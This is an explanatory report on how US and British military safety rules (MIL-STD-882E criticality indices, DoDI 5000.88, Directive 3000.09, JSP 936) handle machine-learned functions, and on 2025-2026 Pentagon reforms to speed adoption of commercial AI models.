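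Instead of probability, engineers consider how much control the software has over equipment that could hurt someone. They assign each software function to one of five categories:

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to step in safely |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately |
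| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards against each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information that operators use but do not need to act on to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor gives safety-related information |

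The category and the severity of the possible accident together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This grid looks like the risk matrix, but the department warns that it does not measure risk. It sets how much work engineers must do on the software, which the department calls the level of rigour:

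| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk rating if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety matter |

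If a programme leaves any of these tasks unfinished, the manager must decide in writing whether to pay for the work or ask the appropriate official to accept the risk. Skipping a task at index 1 creates a high risk, which the component acquisition executive must sign for and the users must agree to. A manager who is two months late therefore cannot drop the code analysis to catch up unless someone more senior accepts the resulting accident risk.

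Finishing the tasks gives engineers some confidence in the software and a list of faults, but it does not show that the software is safe. Engineers still have to rate the risk from any faults that remain.

### A drone that chooses where to land

Suppose an army wants a 150-kilogram drone to deliver supplies to soldiers in the field. A learned vision system uses a downward-facing camera to pick a clear patch of ground. The hazard is that someone is standing on the patch it picks. The drone could kill that person, so the severity is catastrophic.

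In the first design, the vision system picks the spot and the drone descends, and nothing else can intervene. This is category 1, so the index is 1 and the programme must complete the full set of tasks.

In the second design, engineers add an independent cut-off, consisting of a heat sensor and a short conventional program that stops the descent if anything warm is underneath. The cut-off shares no camera, processor or software with the vision system. The vision system moves to category 2, but its index is still 1 because the grid gives the first two categories the same index when the hazard is catastrophic. The programme therefore has the same tasks to do, although the drone is safer.

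For category 3, someone or something else must complete the landing command, and the drone needs more than one independent safeguard. Engineers might add a radar that detects movement below and make the drone hover at 15 metres until a soldier on the ground has looked at the landing spot and pressed a button.

| Design | Category | Index | Code analysis required? | Rating if tasks are unfinished |
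|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system alone | 1 | 1 | Yes | High |
| With one independent cut-off | 2 | 1 | Yes | High |
| With two safeguards and a soldier's confirmation | 3 | 2 | No | Serious |

Reducing the severity would also help. If the drone were so light that it could at worst partially disable someone, the severity would fall to critical, and the design with one cut-off would drop to index 2.

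The cut-off needs its own analysis, since lives now depend on it. The main attraction of the design is that an engineer can read and test the cut-off's code, which may be only a few hundred lines that compare a temperature with a threshold. Sandia's engineers similarly based nuclear weapon safety on a few parts whose behaviour they understood.

The benefit depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose the vision system misses one person in 1,000 and the cut-off misses one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both systems miss the same person one time in 100,000. But if rotor dust blinds both sensors on one landing in 500, the combined failure rate is at least one in 500, which is 200 times higher.

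The cut-off can also hurt the programme's performance. If it mistakes warm rocks for people, the drone will abandon landings and soldiers will go without ammunition. A manager with a delivery target would then have a reason to make the cut-off less sensitive.

### What the analysis finds in a trained network

At index 1, engineers must analyse "requirements, architecture, design, and code". For the drone's vision system, each analysis finds something, but none covers the weights well:

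- **Requirements:** Engineers can write that the drone must not choose a spot within ten metres of a person. The network's idea of a person, however, comes from its training pictures. If those contain nobody lying under a camouflage net, the written requirement will not reveal the gap.
- **Architecture:** A diagram shows which sensors feed the network and what it controls. This is useful for finding shared power supplies and missing safeguards, but does not show which pictures the network will get wrong.
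- **Design:** Engineers can check how training penalised mistakes. If it penalised missing a person no more than missing a boulder, that is a design fault they can find and correct. A better penalty still does not guarantee the result.
- **Code:** The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds. Engineers may be able to show that it does so correctly, but the decision about where to land depends on the weights.

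One common code check requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. This works well for conventional software, where a dangerous fault may be in a branch that rarely runs. A neural network has few branches and performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so a few photographs might run almost all of its code without showing whether it can recognise a soldier in the snow.

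Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, conclude that engineers probably cannot complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic accident. If so, the rule on unfinished tasks gives a sensible result. It classes a network that lands a heavy drone among people with nothing to stop it as a high risk, which a senior official has to sign for.

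The greater danger is that a programme analyses only the few pages of code that run the network, declares the task complete and never records a high risk. A reviewer could object that the standard defines software to include "computer data" as well as instructions. On that reading, the network's weights are part of the software, and the task is not complete until the programme has analysed them.

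### Change 1 and the 62 gaps

Change 1, the 2023 amendment on civilian harm, added nothing about AI or autonomy, according to Hales's list of its contents. It may still affect machine learning indirectly, because contractors must now identify any requirements for reducing civilian harm that apply to their system. For a target recogniser that uses machine learning, these could include not mistaking a hospital for a barracks.

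The Air Force drafted revision F of the standard in January 2021. The cover letter called the standard's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" (Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). The draft included a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished.

DeLuca and Vega do not list the 62 gaps that the working group later found in the standard, so it is unclear how many concern AI. Some probably do, since the Pentagon's chief AI office is represented in the group. If the department approves a revision, the Air Force will publish it in stages, as revision F and then revision G, and either could cover AI.

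The department is teaching methods that the standard does not contain. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an online course for safety engineers that covers a criticality index for machine learning and ways to show that the AI rigour tasks are complete. A more advanced course was in preparation in October 2024. The department also has a guide to safety principles for unmanned systems, which assesses the state of AI (Department of Defense, *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*). Contractors do not have to follow the methods or the guide unless the programme writes them into the contract.

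### The Navy's way round the code check

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the safety of Navy weapons, paid for much of the early work on accident risk in machine-learned functions. Nagy and Sivapragasam tested the standard on a hypothetical system in which two robots carry hazardous packages through a town to one recipient. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident. Each robot recognises the recipient with a neural network trained partly on artificial images.

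The first stage of the standard's method worked, but problems began with the rigour tasks. In the first stage, engineers could identify the dangerous functions, rate their severity and choose a control category without knowing whether a function used machine learning.

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend first asking whether the function needs machine learning at all. If conventional code would work, the programme should use it. If not, the engineers should explain whether a person or a conventional device could check the model's output. If neither can, they should document the model's weaknesses, where its training data came from and whether anyone independent will review the data.

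Nagy and Miller developed the idea of adding human involvement. They list 31 possible causes of failure in AI systems, from mislabelled training data to operators who trust the machine too much. A weapon has a dozen or more functions, such as navigating and identifying targets, so there are hundreds of combinations of function and cause to examine. The user of their hypothetical robot can intervene in several ways, including taking manual control, checking the recipient by eye and switching from the learned method to a conventional one. They argue that with enough human involvement, the function becomes less critical and no longer needs the code check.

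This is reasonable if the person can prevent the accident. On Patriot, an operator's approval of each shot resembled part of category 3, but it was a weak independent safeguard when the operator had little time and relied on the same software for information. A programme that adds a confirmation button to avoid analysing a network could repeat this mistake and receive a better rating.

The Navy's other approach was to write new tasks for learned functions. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, describes fourteen, across five stages of development from requirements to testing. Green explains that the confidence a function needs determines which tasks apply, and that each task consists of questions for the developers. The questions direct attention to the data and training, where mistakes are likely. But a set of answers is harder to judge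 than a completed code check, and a manager could more easily call it finished. The Army takes a similar view. Its slides on AI safety, published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, state that the level of rigour "requires adaptation" for the way engineers develop AI.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Some safety engineers would start instead with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed and which treats an accident as a failure of control that need not involve a broken part. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too early or too late. Then they look for reasons why that might happen. On the drone, "descend" is dangerous when someone is below.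 The soldier might press the button because a screen shows the spot as clear, and the screen might be repeating what the vision system reported. In that case the claim to category 3 fails even though nothing has broken, because the soldier's confirmation is not independent.

The main advantage claimed for STPA over a risk matrix is that it finds causes of accidents without needing a probability that nobody can estimate. Analysts filling in a matrix tend to think about parts that fail, and may give a hazard a low probability because the parts are reliable. Green takes from Leveson's work, among other lessons, that reliable software is not necessarily safe and that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety.

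*A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence for this. It applied STPA to the warning system of a version of the Army's Black Hawk helicopter with electronic flight controls, and compared the results with a separate analysis that used traditional methods. STPA found the causes that the traditional analysis had found, plus others involving design flaws, crew behaviour and interactions between components. However, Leveson co-wrote the paper, and one helicopter is a small sample.

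The Army has also widened what it examines when software uses AI. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) analyses drones launched from other aircraft, and covers the command post, operators, friendly forces and noncombatants. This wider scope would have been relevant to Patriot because its victims belonged to other services.

STPA covers only part of the safety process. It produces a list of dangerous situations but does not rank them, and under the American rules a risk's rating determines which official must accept it. The results also depend on who draws the diagram, and analysing a large system can produce more scenarios than a programme has time to deal with. For a learned model, STPA can show that failing to detect a person would be dangerous and suggest a safeguard, but it cannot show how often the model will fail.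 STPA is probably most useful before the control category is chosen, to check whether the safeguards are really independent.

### Reviews for autonomous weapons

The US has a separate policy for weapons that choose their own targets, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It is meant to prevent unintended engagements by reducing failures, according to GovCon Wire's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive; Kathleen Hicks Quoted*. The current version dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

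Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Both must also undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, first by developers and then in operational conditions. The tests should give confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy trying to defeat it, keep to the time and area the commander intended, and stop or prompt for instructions if it cannot. If the weapon changes later, for example because its model has learned from new data, testers must check that its safety features still work.

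The directive relies partly on ordinary system safety. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, note that the military departments must build system safety into the design and the under secretary for research and engineering sets standards for testing and safety certification.

Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Two of the three officials at each stage are outside the programme's acquisition chain, so the review is further removed from schedule pressure than ordinary risk acceptance is. The deputy secretary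 can waive the review for urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed missile attacks under an operator's supervision. Patriot would probably qualify, although it has shot down friendly aircraft. The supply drone is unarmed, so the directive would not apply to it at all. Only the safety standard would cover a landing accident, even one that killed a soldier.

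### The directive in 2026

A national security memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story in Formosa Deportiva. The deadline fell in early September, so a programme applying the 2023 rules should check for a newer edition.

The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons help determine which weapons need a senior review, and they are one source of dispute. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure.

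Military doctrine also changed in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved new targeting principles that foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

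The change would also affect how the safety standard classifies the software. If a person must complete a command, the software may qualify for category 3. If the AI acts and a person only watches, the software belongs in category 2 when the person has enough time to intervene, and otherwise in category 1. In either of those two categories, software that could kill people by accident would be at index 1, and the programme would have to do the code analysis that engineers cannot do properly on a learned model.

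Congress has considered putting some of these duties into law. A text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would make it policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight" to ensure that operations follow rules including the law of war and weapon safety rules. Another proposal would create a separate programme for reporting AI incidents. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an incident could be unintended harm, behaviour outside approved limits or a material loss of performance. Accidents and performance shortfalls would then go into one reporting system. This might have helped with Patriot, where officials treated the same software error as several different problems.

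### The 2025 testing guidebook

In February 2025 the Pentagon's office for developmental testing issued a guidebook on systems that contain AI. Its advice does not change who may accept a risk. It recommends testing throughout a system's life, starting with the data and the model, then the model inside the complete system, and then the system with the people who will use it. Testing continues after fielding because the system's surroundings may change even if the model does not.

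Testing suits learned systems better than the code check does. For the drone, testers would keep one set of pictures away from the developers, so that the model could not have learned the answers, and would include snow, dust and people under nets. But some of the time for testing comes out of the programme's schedule, and the guidebook has no rule like the one that turns an unfinished task into a formal risk. A programme could cut the snow trials to save a month, and nobody would have to sign for the omission unless someone had treated the trials as part of the standard's safety testing.

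### Britain's JSP 936

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a set of internal rules for all its uses of AI, from office software to weapons. The rules put into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, which include reliability, human responsibility and reducing bias and harm.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees its projects' compliance with the principles. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their AI and keep the assessment up to date. Riskier projects need more senior approval, and the most serious cases go to ministers. The American senior review depends mainly on what a weapon does, so the British system, which goes by risk, can cover a wider range of projects, including some that are not weapons.

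The existing safety system still covers accident risk. The evidence about a learned model goes into the safety case for the equipment that contains it, and the duty holder remains accountable for the risk to life. The drone's safety case might claim that the drone will not land on anyone in daylight on open ground, and support this with tests of the vision system and an analysis of the cut-off. These conditions matter because a model that works on a summer training area may fail in snow.

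The ALARP test applies to the drone as to other equipment. Fitting a £3,000 cut-off to each of 500 drones would cost £1.5 million, which the ministry would struggle to call grossly disproportionate if the cut-offs prevented even one death. But the number of deaths prevented depends on how often the vision system misses people, which is hard to estimate for a learned model.

The US handles the accident risk of AI through its existing system safety process and requires an additional policy review for certain autonomous weapons. Britain handles accident risk through its existing safety cases and duty holders, and has a separate process for the ethical risks of AI.

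Responsibilities overlap under the British arrangement, because a model that fails to recognise people in dark clothing is both an ethical problem and a safety hazard. The AI officer might assume the duty holder is dealing with it, and the duty holder might take the ethical approval as a sign that someone has already dealt with it. On Ajax, concerns stalled between organisations in much this way. A project could reduce the danger by entering the fault in both the ethics and safety records and making one named person responsible for getting the model fixed.

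## Commercial AI models in the US military: the speed rules of 2025 and 2026

The rules for machine learning in weapons suit a drone or missile that one programme develops for one purpose. US forces also use frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies such as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell these models to many kinds of customer, and the same model can draft a memo, plan a convoy or help choose targets. Since November 2025 the Department of War has pushed its staff to put new equipment, and these models in particular, into use much faster. It has kept the rules on accepting accident risk but changed who applies them and how much time they have.

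### The reform of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a reform of defence acquisition. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described "speed to capability" as the reform's guiding principle. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* called for a wartime footing and a "mandate to accept more risk".

That phrase does not distinguish programme risk from accident risk. Most of the measures concern programme risk. The department wants officials to buy products that arrive sooner, even if they miss some requirements, and wants cash awards for managers who take risks that succeed. A manager can usually tell within a year or two whether dropping a requirement saved time. An accident risk may take much longer to show, so a manager who left a badly placed fuel line alone could collect an award for prompt delivery years before it caused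 a fire. The department also wants managers to stay in their posts longer, which would help a little.

The strategy says that speed "must not compromise" technical excellence and that technical experts should help manage hazards. But it also says that having too many technical warrant holders, the engineers with formal authority over a particular subject, caused delays and overspending. Under the strategy, programme leaders supervise these experts and rate their performance, and the experts help reduce the amount of testing a weapon needs for certification.

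This is close to the opposite of SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme, in which the technical authority does not work for the programme manager and can keep a submarine in port. The passage on technical experts makes no exception for submarines. The complaint has some merit, though, because an engineer who would be blamed for an accident but never for a delay has little reason to approve a sound but unfamiliar design.

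### Who accepts a serious accident risk now

The reform replaces programme executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who have more control over money, requirements and staff across a group of related programmes. Congress included the new executives in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 (Schwartz, 2026, *Department of War Acquisition Reform*). The Army planned to replace a dozen programme executive offices with six portfolio executives (Sherman, 2025, *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul*). The U.S. Air Force reports that it has appointed them for all 17 of its portfolios (*Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*).

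DoDI 5000.88, the engineering instruction, still assigns the acceptance of serious accident risks to an official at programme executive officer level. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), an Air Force notice, makes the two terms synonymous in the service's process model from 4 July 2026 but does not mention accident risk. The most natural reading is that the portfolio executive now accepts serious risks. The component acquisition executive still accepts high risks, and the user representative must still agree in both cases.

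The Osprey's risks stayed open for years because the people tracking them could not pay for new gears. The change could help, since a portfolio executive who can move money between programmes might accept a serious risk and fund the fix on the same day.

But the same executive now usually decides whether a programme may proceed and, under the strategy, also supervises its engineers and testers. The Army's executives will also have less time for each decision. If six people replace twelve and the number of serious risks stays the same, each will have twice as many to consider.

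### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

In a memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its staff to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth, who issued the memorandum, launched seven projects. One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

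Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, "test and evaluation and certification", and other activities. This could mean removing whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or cutting back the testing itself. The order's list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading.

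The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not set by an act of Congress.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. If he meant that, Hegseth was telling staff to tolerate models that sometimes behave in unintended ways. But elsewhere the memorandum uses "aligned" and "aligns" for agreement between policies, so he may have meant that offices should not wait until all their plans match. The surrounding passage, about speed of learning and adoption, fits either meaning.

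Whichever he meant, he ranks two kinds of risk before anyone has assessed a particular system. A general statement that slowness is worse cannot replace the decision that DoDI 5000.88 requires on each hazard, but it can influence an official who must choose between two defensible estimates.

The memorandum's measures of success could have a similar effect. Hegseth asked for figures on the speed of deployment, use of the systems and their effect on missions, and wanted future funding to depend mainly on the last two. The public text contains no requirement to count harmful errors, and a project office that reports monthly on speed but never on errors will tend to concentrate on speed.

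### Which safety rules the board could waive

In the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction issued that September, officials cite three sections of federal law as the basis for operational testing. Most of the rules on accident risk have no such basis and come from the department itself:

| Rule | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline before a major programme spends money on development | Federal law | No |
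| Operational testing of major programmes | Federal law | No |
| A named official's acceptance of accident risk, with users' agreement for serious and high risks | DoDI 5000.88 | Apparently |
| Hazard analysis and the risk matrix | MIL-STD-882E, through contracts | Apparently, though officials might also have to amend contracts |
| Senior review of some autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently, and the deputy secretary can already waive it for urgent need |

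Congress has therefore protected a programme's cost and schedule targets by law, while the requirement that someone sign to accept a risk of death is only departmental policy. There is no public sign that the board has waived an accident-risk rule, and it probably deals mainly with contracting, data and network approvals. But the memorandum does not exclude safety rules from those the board can waive.

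The under secretary who runs the board also sets the department's policy on system safety and developmental testing, and so should at least understand what a safety waiver would give up. But an office that wants to skip a test does not have to persuade anyone outside the organisation that wrote the testing policy.

### The case for speed

Delay can also kill people. Suppose an army loses ten soldiers a month on supply convoys, and a new route-planning model would reduce that to eight. Delaying the model for six months of evaluation would then lead to 12 more deaths. The evaluation would be worth it only if it prevented more than 12 deaths, perhaps by finding a fault that would otherwise kill one soldier a month for over a year before anyone noticed. The ordinary safety process does not count deaths caused by waiting, although a hazard tracking system would record those caused by the fault.

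Slow approval can also keep worse software in use. Getting permission to run a system on a military network can take 12 to 18 months, according to the defence policy website War on the Rocks. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a unit that waited that long would receive a model several versions out of date. That model would be less safe to use if the newer versions make fewer mistakes.

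Users also find faults that testers miss, because three million people will ask a model questions that no test team would think of. Hegseth wanted their feedback within days.

These are good arguments for using a model immediately for memos and spreadsheets. They are weaker when errors are rare or hard to notice, as Patriot's were. The convoy example also depends on knowing that the new model saves two lives a month, which somebody has to measure. Delaying the model for a one-month trial on past convoys would mean two more deaths under the same assumptions, but it might show whether the benefit is real.

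### Whether the department can test what it deploys

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks called the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue, but argued that the department had not built the capacity to evaluate the models it was adopting.

According to the article, US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the current models, so they are poor evidence of how well the system works now. The article criticises the lack of newer figures outside the programme.

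The department often relies on tests supplied by the companies that sell the models, as British officials relied on the manufacturer's calculator for Ajax. On 1 May 2026 the department increased the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, so independent testers have many more models to examine.

In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of DOT&E, the operational test office, by about half and gave it seven days to do so. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In its acquisition strategy, the Department of War describes its changes to the office as removing redundancy, and it gives oversight of most testing to the military departments. The services may still test the dropped programmes, but they are also waiting for the equipment.

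The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found another shortage at the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, Oliverio (2026) reported in October in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Even a full staff of ten could not check the work of three million users, so the office would have to set methods for others to follow, and it would probably struggle to do that with three. The staffing figure does not show that any model has caused harm.

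In March 2026, two months after the 30-day rule, the department was asking companies to propose a common system for testing new models as they come out, Peck reported. The system would simulate failing networks and hostile attempts to confuse a model. It would also compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone, which matters because a good model can still make a team perform worse if the team stops checking its answers.

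War on the Rocks argues that better evaluation would speed adoption, since operators bypass tools they do not trust. It also warns that operators defer too readily to a model that writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates. A tester who tells operators where a model is unreliable helps with both problems. The department's record offers some support for the claim that cutting rules is not enough. According to the article, the department missed the July 2026 deadline Hegseth had set for the seven projects' first demonstrations.

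### Gaps in the software pathway

More testers would not help much if programmes did not know what to ask them for. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined the guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's preferred process for developing software in frequent small releases.

Lugo and Davis invented two programmes. One uses AI to combine images, radar and intercepted signals and recommend targets to a human operator. The other uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the pathway's planning phase and looked for guidance on five concerns. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction or a clear trigger for a decision, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

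Existing guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. The targeting programme did worse:

| Concern | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how well people labelled it |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate documents that a programme may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model version |
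| Upkeep after fielding | Partial | No set trigger for retraining the model or approving it again |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required check that operators can override the system |

The gap in upkeep matters most under a 30-day rule. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme may treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. Acceptance under the safety standard covers one system configuration, so replacing the model should normally prompt a new assessment. If nothing in the pathway triggers one, a programme could change the model several times a year while relying on the acceptance signed for the first version.

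One person did all the study's ratings. The programmes were imaginary, so the study shows what the documents call for, not what real offices do. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier. They do not include MIL-STD-882E, so the study does not test how well the accident-risk process itself handles AI. Still, the comparison with the flight planner suggests that the gaps come from the AI rather than from general vagueness in the pathway.

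### The presidential directives of June 2026

President Trump signed two directives on AI in June. The first, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with cyber security. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and invites companies to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The department could use the early access to start its own safety tests, which would roughly double the time available under the 30-day rule, but the order does not require this.

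The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is closer to accident risk. In it, Trump required national security agencies to assure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test it rigorously. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct the system. Five months after Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, Trump had made something very like alignment a requirement, which a departmental board presumably cannot waive.

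The directive also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, or by early October, and called for a national security test range for AI if Congress provides the money. But it does not make one office responsible for assurance. The qualities that testing must protect include confidentiality, reliability and availability, but the list does not mention injury or death. The definition of AI incident response similarly covers poor performance and lost data. A model could have every listed quality and still give a confident answer that leads to someone's death, unless testers count such an answer as unreliable.

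Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Commanders have good reason not to want a supplier to switch off a system during an operation, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would also need the government's approval to correct it.

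Commentators disagree about whether the June directives favour caution or speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful approach, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Both can be right, because Klare compares the directives with Trump's earlier ones, which had few such safeguards, and Small Wars Journal compares the second directive with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced. The directives call for more testing than Hegseth did in January, but faster adoption is still the first of the second directive's four stated aims. War on the Rocks attributes a one-month deployment deadline to the second directive, but the public text contains no such deadline, and the 30-day rule comes from the January memorandum.

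### The software instruction of September 2026

DoW Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software*, took effect on 8 September. It covers almost all the department's software, including commercial products, but excludes research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or use. It applies to software that contains AI and to the use of AI to write software.

If AI writes or changes code that performs a safety-critical function, a person must review and approve it. Reviewers must look for safety implications as well as security flaws and bugs. Developers remain fully accountable for the code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that staff could be held responsible if something goes badly wrong.

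For software that contains AI, the Department of War requires four steps:

1. Decide what risks the particular use creates and how to reduce them.
2. Set measurable standards of performance.
3. Check before deployment that the model meets the standards and that the measures against the risks are satisfactory.
4. Keep monitoring performance while the model is in use.

This is a corrective to the January memorandum, since a programme that follows this approach cannot put a model into use merely because 30 days are nearly up. It also addresses part of the gap in upkeep that Lugo and Davis found, although it sets no common threshold for retraining or withdrawing a model.

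The instruction does not connect these steps to the accident-risk process, and its references include neither MIL-STD-882E nor DoDI 5000.88. A team must reduce the risks of an AI tool to a satisfactory level, but the instruction does not require it to rate a possible death as catastrophic, refer a serious risk to a portfolio executive or ask the users' representative to agree. Those duties still apply if the tool belongs to an acquisition programme that follows DoDI 5000.88. Otherwise, the developers are accountable for the code, but nobody has formally accepted the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. Offices can apply for an exception to any part of the instruction through an online portal.

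### Why a chatbot may never enter the safety process

Suppose a logistics officer asks a chatbot whether a bridge with a 40-tonne limit can carry a 60-tonne vehicle. The chatbot's answer is yes, so the officer approves the route. The bridge collapses and two soldiers die.

If a programme had developed a conventional route planner for this job, its engineers would have asked what happens when it gives the wrong limit. The function provides safety-related information and an error could kill someone, so it would have a criticality index of 3 even in the standard's "influential" category. The engineers would have to analyse the planner's requirements and architecture and do in-depth safety testing, or have someone accept the risk of leaving that work unfinished.

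The chatbot may go through none of this because of how the department buys it. Lugo and Davis note that the department often acquires such tools through licences and contracts for whole platforms. The safety standard applies only if a contract cites it, and there is no obvious reason to cite it in a contract for office software. There may be no programme manager looking for hazards and no hazard tracking system to record them in.

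Even a careful buyer would find it hard to fill in the risk matrix, because engineers rate the hazards of a stated use, and a chatbot's users decide what to use it for after the department has bought it. A chatbot rated as a writing aid appears to have no effect on safety, but an officer who asks it about a bridge is using it as an engineering tool without anyone else knowing.

After the accident, investigators might well blame the officer for not checking the limit. That would be partly fair, but it would repeat the Army's habit with Patriot of treating software faults as operator problems.

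A model that only recommends targets can escape review in a similar way. It does not select and engage targets itself, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and does not need the senior review. If it mistakes a school for a barracks and a commander approves the strike, the weapon hits what the crew aimed at. Officials may then investigate an intelligence failure or a possible breach of the law of war without recording a software hazard.

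Small error rates matter when a model has this many users. Suppose three million people each ask one question a month on which someone's safety depends. The model gets one in 1,000 wrong, users catch 99 percent of the mistakes, and one in 100 of the rest kills someone. The chance of a death is one in 10 million per question, which would count as improbable on the safety standard's example scale. Across the department, there would be 30 uncaught errors a month and between three and four deaths a year. They would happen in different units for different reasons, so it could take a long time for anyone to link them to the same model.

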